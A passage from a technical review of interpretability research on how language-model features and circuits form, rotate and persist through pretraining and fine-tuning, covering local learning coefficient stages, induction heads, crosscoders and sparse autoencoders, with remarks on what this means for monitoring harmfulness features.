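The same stages appeared in five runs from different random seeds, except that LM5 split into smaller stages in three of them. Simpler statistics based on the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. The placement of the boundaries depends on choices such as the amount of smoothing. Hoogland and colleagues also found the boundaries first and then looked for changes in behavior, which makes a match easier to find, though they had good reason to expect the induction heads, which were a known structure.

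The stages in which the LLC falls are the most relevant to what happens to existing structure. The free-energy account of the toy models predicts that the LLC will rise, because the network reaches a lower loss by becoming more complex. A fall suggests that the network is simplifying something it has already learned, as in the cleanup phase of grokking. In LR3 and LR4, many weights in the regression model's last normalization step went to zero, so the model read its answer from only a few dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They don't know what became simpler in LM3, and there is still no full theory of these stages.

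The simplification made the regression model worse at learning from context on inputs much larger than usual, even as the model kept improving on typical inputs throughout LR3 and LR4. A language model's handling of rare dangerous requests could get worse in the same way.

### Induction heads

The attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, each bringing in information from earlier tokens in a different way. An *induction head* continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the score of B.

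In the language model, two heads in different layers do this together. Suppose the text has already mentioned the name Dursley, which the model receives as "D", "urs" and "ley". A *previous-token head* in the first layer adds to the vector for "urs" the information that "D" came just before it. When "D" appears again, the induction head in the second layer finds "urs", which is marked as following a "D", and predicts it. This works even for a name that never appeared in training. The two heads form the *induction circuit*, which Olsson and colleagues studied in *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

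Hoogland and colleagues measured the two kinds of head on random sequences of tokens, where memorized phrases don't help. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. In LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token. At the same time, the model's loss on the 500th token of a text dropped relative to its loss on the 50th, so it was making better use of the preceding text.

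This ability began to develop before it appeared in the model's behavior, although researchers often cite its appearance as an example of a sudden change in training. The heads that later formed the circuit had already begun to pass information to each other in LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of it. In grokking, too, an abrupt change in behavior follows a longer period of hidden development.

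### In-context learning that disappears

The ability to learn from context can also disappear with further training. Singh and colleagues reported this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), using transformers that had to label an item after seeing other labeled items. A model can do this *in context*, by copying the label of a matching example, or *in weights*, by remembering which label belongs to which item. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still increasing. In longer runs, it peaked and then slowly gave way to in-weights learning, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when copying from the context was enough to solve the whole training task.

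A later paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that the model's final strategy still uses parts of the in-context learning circuitry. This strategy is a hybrid, in which the context constrains what the model recalls from its weights. The hybrid competes with in-context learning, but in the paper's setup, in-context learning could emerge quickly only if the hybrid was slowly developing alongside it.

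There are several explanations for why memory replaces copying from context. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews one, that copying is at first more accurate for rare classes, but memory overtakes it once the model has seen enough examples of each. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the replacement as a trade-off between loss and complexity. It found the same effect in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads, so the cause is probably not specific to those heads. The order is roughly the reverse of grokking, because a general method comes first and a more memorized one replaces it.

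This qualifies the idea that training preserves whatever the training data exercise. The data constantly exercised in-context learning, but the model lost it because another mechanism worked equally well or better on the same data. In ungrokking, models also lost a general solution, but only after researchers cut the training data. Here the data stayed the same, so a general harmfulness feature might be at risk even if its training examples never became scarcer. However, the in-context learning experiments used small classification tasks, and the induction heads in Hoogland and colleagues' language model were still present at the end of training.

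### From whole models to single heads

The LLC is a single number for the whole model, so dividing training into stages by it is likely to reveal only large changes. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages, and they don't claim that their list is complete. A harmfulness feature could change direction, or lose its connection to refusal, without producing a plateau in the LLC curve.

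Researchers have since refined the method to make it more sensitive. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) perturbed the weights of one head at a time, keeping the others fixed, in the same kind of two-layer language model. Heads with the same function had similar coefficient curves over training, so sorting the curves by shape recovered the head types. Heads that memorize many common token combinations had higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction.

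They also measured the loss on different data. The two induction heads had almost equal values on ordinary text, but on computer code one had a clearly higher value. When they *ablated* each head, meaning they removed its output, the head with the higher value did matter more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

One first-layer head seems to have changed function during training. At step 8,500, removing it made the model worse at predicting one set of token combinations. By the end of training, removing it mostly made the model worse at predicting closing brackets. Wang and colleagues think that several first-layer heads stopped handling simple combinations and began to supply information to second-layer heads that handle complex ones, such as nested brackets. Patching experiments support this.

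### Susceptibilities

*Susceptibilities* measure how a head responds to a small change in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a head *C* to token *y* after context *x* as

*χ* = −Cov[*φ*(*w*), *ℓ*(*w*) − *L*(*w*)]

where *φ* is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of *C* are disturbed, *ℓ* is the loss on that token and *L* is the average loss. Cov is the covariance over SGLD samples. Suppose three samples raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, while the token's loss minus the average is 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.02 and *χ* is −0.02. Disturbing the head harms this prediction more than most, so the head probably helps to make it. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

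Baker and colleagues calculated these values for all 16 heads of the small language model on many thousands of tokens. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for every head and accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. The next strongest accounted for less than 2 percent but separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest in all four random seeds. As with CKA, a score dominated by the largest source of variance would have missed this separation.

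*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracked susceptibilities over training. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence gradually separated from the others as the induction circuit formed. A group of spaces and line breaks also split off, which led the researchers to a previously unnoticed structure that seems to count spacing tokens. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) turned to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as variable names in mathematics or words like "thus" and "therefore". Half of the clusters matched features from SAEs, and the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality the method's main limitation.

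### A test on a larger model

Researchers couldn't tell whether the sampler's results mean the same thing in a large model until they had an independently identified circuit to compare them with. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used interventions to find that 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components help it close brackets. They then measured the geometry of the loss around every component at 154 checkpoints.

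Standard SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions and meant it was no longer sampling near the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the sampling to weights that keep the predictions nearly the same.

The agreement was partial. Between successive checkpoints, changes in how sensitive the predictions were to a component's weights had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating that component. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a shared trend. A count of the directions that the data constrain, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with ablation effects outside the circuit, but only 0.09 within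 it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows in importance mostly along directions that the data already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

At the last checkpoint, LLC estimates and ablation ranked the components similarly on artificial strings of brackets, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation was 0.16.

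## How features form, turn and persist during pretraining

The stages found with the local learning coefficient show when large changes happen in a training run, but not which features change. Ge and colleagues followed individual features through the pretraining of two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using crosscoders, which fit one dictionary of features to many checkpoints at once. Pythia is a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints each, from random weights (step 0) to the end of training (step 143,000). They used 32 checkpoints and a middle layer of each model. Their largest dictionaries had 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

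### Features from initialization and features that emerge

Most features developed in one of two ways. *Initialization features* were present at step 0, before training began. This is possible because even a randomly initialized network produces different activations for different tokens, so a direction in its activations can respond to a particular token. The decoder norms of these features, which indicate a feature's strength at each checkpoint, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. Most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M were initialization features.

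*Emergent features* begin to form around step 1,000 and reach their greatest strength at very different times. Some appear abruptly and others grow gradually.

The loss falls fastest before most of the emergent features exist. To find out what the model learns in that time, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions *P* with the real frequencies *Q* of single tokens and of token pairs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

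*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*)

The divergence between two distributions is 0 when they are identical. Both divergences quickly fell to low values, and the loss came close to the minimum possible using only the frequencies of tokens and token pairs. The team therefore divides pretraining into a statistical phase, in which the model learns these frequencies, and a feature-learning phase.

They also added up the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets, a measure taken from the toy models of superposition. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, to about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They suggest the initialization features were compressed to make room for the emergent ones. This would be re-packing on a large scale, though the features here come from a learned dictionary.

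### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues compared the decoder directions of emergent features in Pythia-160M at every pair of checkpoints. Directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those after it. The features kept rotating after that step, but more slowly, and their final directions were still clearly similar to those just after it.

For many emergent features, the right-angle turn may simply be the moment they appeared. These features are barely present before step 1,000, and a decoder vector of almost zero length still has a direction, even if that direction is mostly noise. Showing that training replaced a direction requires a feature that was clearly present before and after the turn.

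### How long features last

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. Most emergent features were above this threshold at over 60 percent of the checkpoints, which the team takes as evidence that language models robustly retain what they learn.

This percentage depends heavily on the choice of checkpoints. Of the 32, 20 come from before step 10,000, the first 7 percent of training, and 11 of those come from before step 1,000. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66 percent, so a lifetime above 60 percent is close to the maximum for such a feature. The percentage understates how long late features persist. A feature that forms just after step 10,000 and lasts for the remaining 93 percent of training is present at 12 checkpoints at most, or 38 percent.

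The threshold can also have the opposite effect and hide change, since a feature whose norm fades from 1 to 0.35 still counts as fully present, and one that disappears and comes back only gets a lower count. Some threshold was necessary because this crosscoder leaves small norms even where a feature is absent. The team repeated the analysis with every second checkpoint and found nearly the same trends, but this selection gave just as much weight to early training.

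### From word pieces to grammar

Ge and colleagues found that more complex features tended to be strongest later in training, but the relationship was weak. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which a feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

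The order is clearer for specific types of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help continue repeated sequences, and context-specific features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This fits the order in which the heads of the induction circuit form.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B use to make a verb agree with its subject. For each model, they picked checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or in the middle layer's activations, and trained crosscoders on two or three of them at a time. One Pythia triplet covers the checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The first two correspond to roughly steps 500 and 2,000, so they lie on either side of the turn that Ge and colleagues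 found.

After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers score its preference as

*m* = log *P*(wrong word) − log *P*(correct word)

The *indirect effect* (IE) of a feature is the rise in *m* when they set the feature to zero, so a positive effect means that the feature helps. They estimate it from gradients. The *relative indirect effect* is each checkpoint's share of the total:

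RelIE(*c*) = |IE(*c*)| / Σ |IE(*c*′)|

where the sum is over all the checkpoints in the comparison. If a feature has effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, its shares are 10, 30 and 60 percent. Some examples from Pythia-1B:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
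| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early model relied mainly on detectors for particular word pieces and irregular forms, and the later model on grammatical categories. Accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 percent at 4 billion and then stayed about level, but the shift continued. Many of the 100 most influential features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but some clusters mattered at only one of these checkpoints.

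During BLOOM-1B's pretraining, features that worked across many languages replaced several that each worked in only one. Early in training, for example, the model had a main-verb detector that worked only in English. More of the features that mattered most for number agreement were shared across several languages after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, though accuracy was similar. Arabic and Hindi, which have more complex agreement, shared fewer of these features. When a shared feature replaces separate ones, the model has reorganized its representations, because it now groups inputs that it used to keep apart.

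Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether decoder norms indicate which features matter. They removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at pairs of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the ratio of damage between checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative indirect effect but only 0.79 with the relative decoder norm. In one comparison of two early checkpoints, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.32. A feature's long lifetime, as measured by decoder norm, is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps using it in the same way. Ge and colleagues similarly found that when a phrase separated the subject from the verb, which of three features contributed most to the right answer changed during training.

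The relative indirect effect ignores the sign of a feature's effect, so a feature that went from helping to hurting could look stable. The researchers interpreted the features by hand, without seeing the scores, and acknowledge that this is partly subjective. The crosscoder also misses part of what the model computes late in training. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.54 at 286 billion tokens, compared with 0.03 at 1 billion.

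### The order in which skills appear

A detailed history of Pythia would be of little use for understanding other models if different models learned in unrelated orders. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the *implicit curriculum hypothesis*, that skills emerge during pretraining in a stable order that is similar across models, with simple skills emerging before the skills that combine them. They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 tasks that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

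A skill counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model reached 80 percent accuracy on it. Skills emerged in a similar order across models, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.93 for the 45 pairs and an average of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its component skills, and in three cases it emerged before both of them.

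The order in which skills emerged was much less consistent across models when Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a fraction of the model's own best score instead of a fixed threshold. They argue that the relative definition is misleading because a weak model can reach most of a poor best score early. That is reasonable, but if some tasks are easier for every model, every model will pass the fixed threshold of 80 percent on those tasks first, even if no skill depends on another. The consistent order under the fixed threshold is therefore good evidence that models share an order but weaker evidence that skills are built from one another.

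The order was also reflected in the models' activations. For each task, the researchers averaged the activations a model produced when it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, and the researchers could use this relationship to predict the curve of a combined task they had left out (average *R*² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model).

### Collapse, expansion and compression

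Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a whole layer uses. They ran 15,000 pieces of web text through checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, took the last token's activations in the last layer, and computed the effective rank, the measure that Truong applied to grokking networks. They also fitted a power law to the variances. If *λ*ᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th strongest direction, then approximately

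*λ*ᵢ ∝ *i*^(−*α*)

and a larger *α* means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

The loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry of the representation went through three phases. The representation first collapsed onto a few dominant directions while the learning rate was still ramping up. Its effective rank then grew two- to threefold. Finally, variance concentrated in the strongest directions again. This sequence occurred in models of all sizes from 160 million to 12 billion weights. OLMo-2 7B may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

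The phases coincided with different kinds of learning. During the expansion, the models' predictions became more like those of a simple program that looks up the longest matching passage in the training data and counts what came next. The similarity peaked near the end of the phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the compression. Li and colleagues note that these links are mostly correlations.

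All three phases also appeared in a small linear model when some tokens were more frequent than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. The model separated the frequent tokens first. By the time it got to the rare ones, it had no free dimensions left, so gradient descent encoded them mainly along directions that were already strong. If either condition was missing, the representation only expanded and then levelled off.

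Effective rank doesn't measure what happens to individual features. Rotating a layer leaves its rank unchanged, so features can move a long way within a single phase. Weak features can also survive compression. Keeping only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 84 to 23 percent, while removing the strongest directions had little effect. Much useful information evidently stays in the weaker directions, where a rare value-relevant feature would probably be.

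### Loss pressure on a concept

A probe can find a concept at every checkpoint even if training keeps changing how the model encodes it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how strongly the loss depends on a concept's directions at each point in training. They trained a probe for the concept and took the *k* directions that it uses, written as the columns of a matrix *U*. For each token, they also computed the gradient *g*, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if the activations changed. The share of the gradient that lies along the concept's directions is

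*π* = Σ ‖*Uᵀg*‖² / Σ ‖*g*‖²

In a layer with *d* activations, *k* random directions would get a share of *k*/*d* on average, so the measure compares the two:

engagement = log₂(*π* / (*k*/*d*))

The *Concept Energy* is the real probe's engagement minus that of a control probe trained on the same words with random labels. In Pythia-410M, a layer has 1,024 activations and the part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions, so the random share is about 1.5 percent. If the real probe's directions had a share of 5.9 percent and the control's had 2.9 percent, their engagements would be 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy would be 1.

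The team tracked 12 concepts, such as part of speech and whether a word names a person or place, over 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But the claim that loss pressure comes before decodability is fairly fragile, because these counts depend on which point in Concept Energy is used. They fall to 8 and 7 with the highest peak instead of the first, and to 4 and 4 with the point at which half of the total energy has accumulated.

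The repeated peaks are more informative about persistence. About 45 percent of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and Concept Energy could keep fluctuating after decodability had levelled off. The loss can therefore become sensitive to a concept's directions again long after the model has learned the concept. Wang and colleagues suggest that concepts may need continual reinforcement, but the later peaks might also reflect the model re-encoding a concept, and Concept Energy can't distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence that the model uses the concept at all.

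Decodability and behavior also did not change together. A probe for whether the coming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own grammar improved fastest around step 1,400. The model's predictions were closest to the overall frequencies of tokens at step 128 or 256 and then moved away from them, but a token's frequency remained just as easy to decode. The model seems to have changed how it used frequency information partway through ordinary pretraining.

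### Does a crosscoder exaggerate persistence?

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for all checkpoints, which biases it towards features that the checkpoints share. Suppose a model first has a feature for all plural nouns and later replaces it with one for plural subjects. The two fire on many of the same words, so a crosscoder with a limited number of features might represent them as one feature whose direction changes. Researchers would then think the original feature had changed direction when a different feature had replaced it.

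Ge and colleagues reply that forcing unrelated features together would make the reconstruction worse and the features harder to interpret. They also trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint. The crosscoder explained about as much variance as these SAEs with about as few active features, even though each SAE had to fit only one checkpoint. The main patterns also reappeared in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and with a different text dataset. These results make it unlikely that the crosscoder merges unrelated features. They are weaker evidence that it keeps similar features separate, because merging those would reduce reconstruction accuracy only slightly, and every replication also used a crosscoder.

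One of the team's findings supports the objection. Three features in their largest dictionary responded to repeated passages of text, but each existed only during its own period of training. Larger dictionaries had more of these successive features. The team thinks the crosscoder split one concept into several features, and reports that such splitting is rare and mostly affects features that fire often. But the team also suggests that the activation patterns may really have changed slightly. If so, a small dictionary hides real replacements, and a feature's lifetime depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

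An alternative is to train separate SAEs and match their features afterwards. This has the opposite bias, because SAEs trained with different random seeds differ in which features they learn, even when the model hasn't changed. For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows the unembedding matrix through pretraining, uses a crosscoder.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separate sparse autoencoders for seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features that fired on the same tokens, regardless of the features' directions. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold over the first 1,000 steps. Only about 50 features in each model were stable across most of the later checkpoints. Survival depended mostly on how broadly a feature fired. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the broadest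 quarter of features at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest quarter.

By step 1,000, the features that lasted already responded to largely the same things as they would at the end of training, but their directions were almost unrelated to their final ones. These features were present both before and after they turned, which the crosscoder result had not shown. The later layers of the finished Pythia-160M could no longer use the features in their old directions. When Stecher and colleagues put those directions back, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features altogether (0.90).

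Rotation also continues well after the turn. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-70M. A reconstruction that explained 91 percent of the variance at its own checkpoint did worse than guessing the average when applied unchanged to the other checkpoint. After a single rotation of the whole layer, it explained 73 percent. Most of the change was therefore a rotation shared across the layer, and the rest could include stretching and new or lost features. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) likewise reports that a model's behavior settled while the neurons that produced it kept changing.

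The findings of early turnover and later rotation don't depend on the crosscoder, but the claim that most features persist largely does. Broad features probably last through most of pretraining, though their directions change. Crosscoders may overstate how often narrow features survive, and separate SAEs almost certainly understate it. Harmfulness is likely to be a narrow feature in ordinary text, and Stecher and colleagues excluded any feature that fired on less than 0.5 percent of tokens. A developer who built a harmfulness monitor early in pretraining would probably have to realign it later, even if the feature survived.

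## What fine-tuning keeps, alters and adds

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its features and uses far less data than pretraining, so we might expect it to leave most of those features unchanged. Studies with probes and circuits largely support this, but studies with sparse dictionaries have produced conflicting results, partly because of how the dictionaries work.

### Early evidence from BERT

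BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in missing words, was a standard model to fine-tune around 2020. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained copies of 12-layer BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), finding the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing a sentence's grammar. They then trained fresh probes for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech. Most scores fell by 0.5 to 2 points out of 100, while runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.7. The same probes scored 6 to 41 points lower on a BERT with random weights, so fine-tuning had kept nearly all the linguistic information.

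The changes were mostly in the upper layers. The team measured them by correlating the similarities between pairs of tokens before and after fine-tuning. This measure, like CKA, ignores rotation. For the inference task, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. Fine-tuning on reading comprehension changed the model noticeably above layer 7, and fine-tuning on parsing did so from layer 4 or 5. When the team froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, only the last two layers had to change for the inference task.

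The representations also changed much more on text like the fine-tuning data than on Wikipedia sentences. A developer who compares two checkpoints only on ordinary text would therefore underestimate the change in the fine-tuning domain. The result also suggests that fine-tuning on tax documents might barely alter how a model represents harmful requests, though the model could still respond to them differently. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuned models often ignore grammar and rely on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share, but Merchant and colleagues showed that the representations still contained the grammatical information.

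In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped activations by label and measured the distances between the groups. Fine-tuning pushed the groups apart even when a simple boundary already separated them. In the upper layers, the distances before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of more than 0.5, and they conclude from this that fine-tuning largely preserves the original spatial structure. That description is generous, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

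They also found that fine-tuning can weaken a distinction that the new task ignores. One task was to distinguish 40 functions of English prepositions, such as marking a place or a time. When they fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech instead, which gives every preposition the same label, all 40 groups moved closer to their nearest neighbours. The accuracy of a new probe for the 40 functions fell from 87.8 to 83.2 percent. After fine-tuning on a closely related preposition task, it was 88.5 percent. By analogy, fine-tuning a model to treat harmful and harmless requests the same way might bring their representations closer together.

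### The same circuit after fine-tuning

A probe can't show whether a model still computes its answers in the same way. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied this for *entity tracking*, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. Their prompts described seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

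"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares how well Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions keep track of which object is in which box. Vicuna was trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic problems. Goat's developers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Arithmetic training improved entity tracking considerably, although the training problems didn't involve objects in boxes.

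In Llama-7B, the team found a circuit of 72 attention heads that could do the task without the other heads. They tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average:

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored at most 1 percent. In the arithmetic models, the original circuit alone did better than all of Llama-7B, but it didn't account for the full improvement. The team then searched those two models directly and found a circuit of 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original heads.

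The circuit works in four steps. The first group of heads gathers information where the box label first appears. A second group, at the label in the question, uses that information to work out the right object's position. A third group passes the position to the end of the prompt, and a fourth uses it to locate the object and retrieve its name. To check that the middle two groups carried position, the team copied those groups' outputs from one prompt, whose answer was, for example, the third object, into another. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt. The groups had the same functions in all four models.

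To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues ran the same prompt through Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model, and replaced the outputs of particular heads in Llama-7B with those from the fine-tuned model. Replacing the outputs of the fourth group of heads raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Replacing those of the third group also helped substantially.

The swap gives evidence about the representations' directions as well as their function. Llama's later layers could use the fine-tuned activations without a map to translate them. If fine-tuning had rotated these representations by a large angle, the swap should have failed. Stecher and colleagues saw such a failure when they put old feature directions back into a fully trained Pythia model. The heads' outputs therefore seem to be features that fine-tuning kept and strengthened.

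This is good evidence for one ability in one family of models, and it fits the "wrapper" account, the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses abilities it already has. However, entity tracking was useful both before and after fine-tuning. The paper also suggests that safe base models would greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behavior. The experiment doesn't support this, because none of the fine-tuning worked against entity tracking.

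### Which features are new in a chat model

With crosscoders, researchers can search thousands of features at once. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, found features that had no direction in the base model and looked like concepts that chat training had added. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version, with a dictionary of 73,728 features. The original type of crosscoder classed 3,176 of them as chat-only, but most of these were also present in the base model.

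The cause was the original version's L1 penalty, which adds up each feature's activation times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can shrink a weak feature's base direction to zero, an effect Minder and colleagues call *complete shrinkage*.

The second artifact, *latent decoupling*, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose its activation is 5 and its direction in each model has length 1. As one shared feature, it adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the penalty. The crosscoder could instead learn a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, which add 5 × 1 = 5 each. Both versions give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so the loss does not favour the shared one. If the crosscoder learns the separate features, the chat-only one looks like a new concept even though the base model has it too.

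A different design, BatchTopK, avoids most of this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalizing their size. One shared feature uses up one place and two separate features use up two, so the crosscoder has a reason to share. The team trained both kinds on five pairs of models and checked whether each apparently new feature also helped explain the earlier model's activations:

| Comparison | New features, L1 | False | New features, BatchTopK | False |
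|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The corrected counts depend on the test and the threshold. The 134 features in Gemma are those whose base direction has almost no length. On the team's other test, where 0 means absent from the base model and 1 means equally present in both models, 301 features scored below 0.2 and 2,035 scored below 0.6, which is still less than 3 percent of the dictionary.

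Many of the new features have a clear meaning. Some respond to questions about the model's own feelings, to false statements by the user or to requests for a summary, and several are connected with refusal. About 40 percent of the new features fire mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's, so many of them seem to concern the chat format.

The team tested whether these features affect behavior by adding them to the base model's activations and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They ranked 3,176 features by how specific each was to the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of a reply, adding the top half closed 50 percent of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the bottom half closed 6 percent. Using the whole dictionary closed 78 percent.

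Measured over full replies, the crosscoder's whole dictionary of features closed only 59 percent of the gap. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. So even a carefully checked list of new features leaves out much of what chat training changed.

The shared features are probably more important for persistence. The BatchTopK crosscoder found 62,373 of them in Gemma. Fine-tuning kept 61 percent of these, in the sense that their base and chat directions had a cosine above 0.9. The directions of the rest changed more, though the crosscoder's own training may account for some of the difference, since 90 percent of shared features met the same threshold in the L1 version.

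BatchTopK is itself biased towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes precedence over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. The corrected counts may therefore be somewhat low. Minder and colleagues also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now applies to different inputs. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only feature with nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so fine-tuning may preserve how some concepts are encoded while changing what the model applies them to.

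### An old dictionary on a fine-tuned model

One can also apply an SAE trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one, instead of fitting a joint dictionary. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning a separate copy on each of four tasks. Three tasks had 2,000 examples each: sentence inference (MultiNLI again), school mathematics (GSM8K) and refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak). The fourth, calling software tools, had only 50.

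Chopra then compared activations before and after on new examples of the same task, and ran both sets through Google's published SAEs for the original model. The table gives the average cosines at an early and a late layer of the model's 26, using the largest SAEs, which have 262,144 features:

| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, SAE features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, SAE features |
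|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
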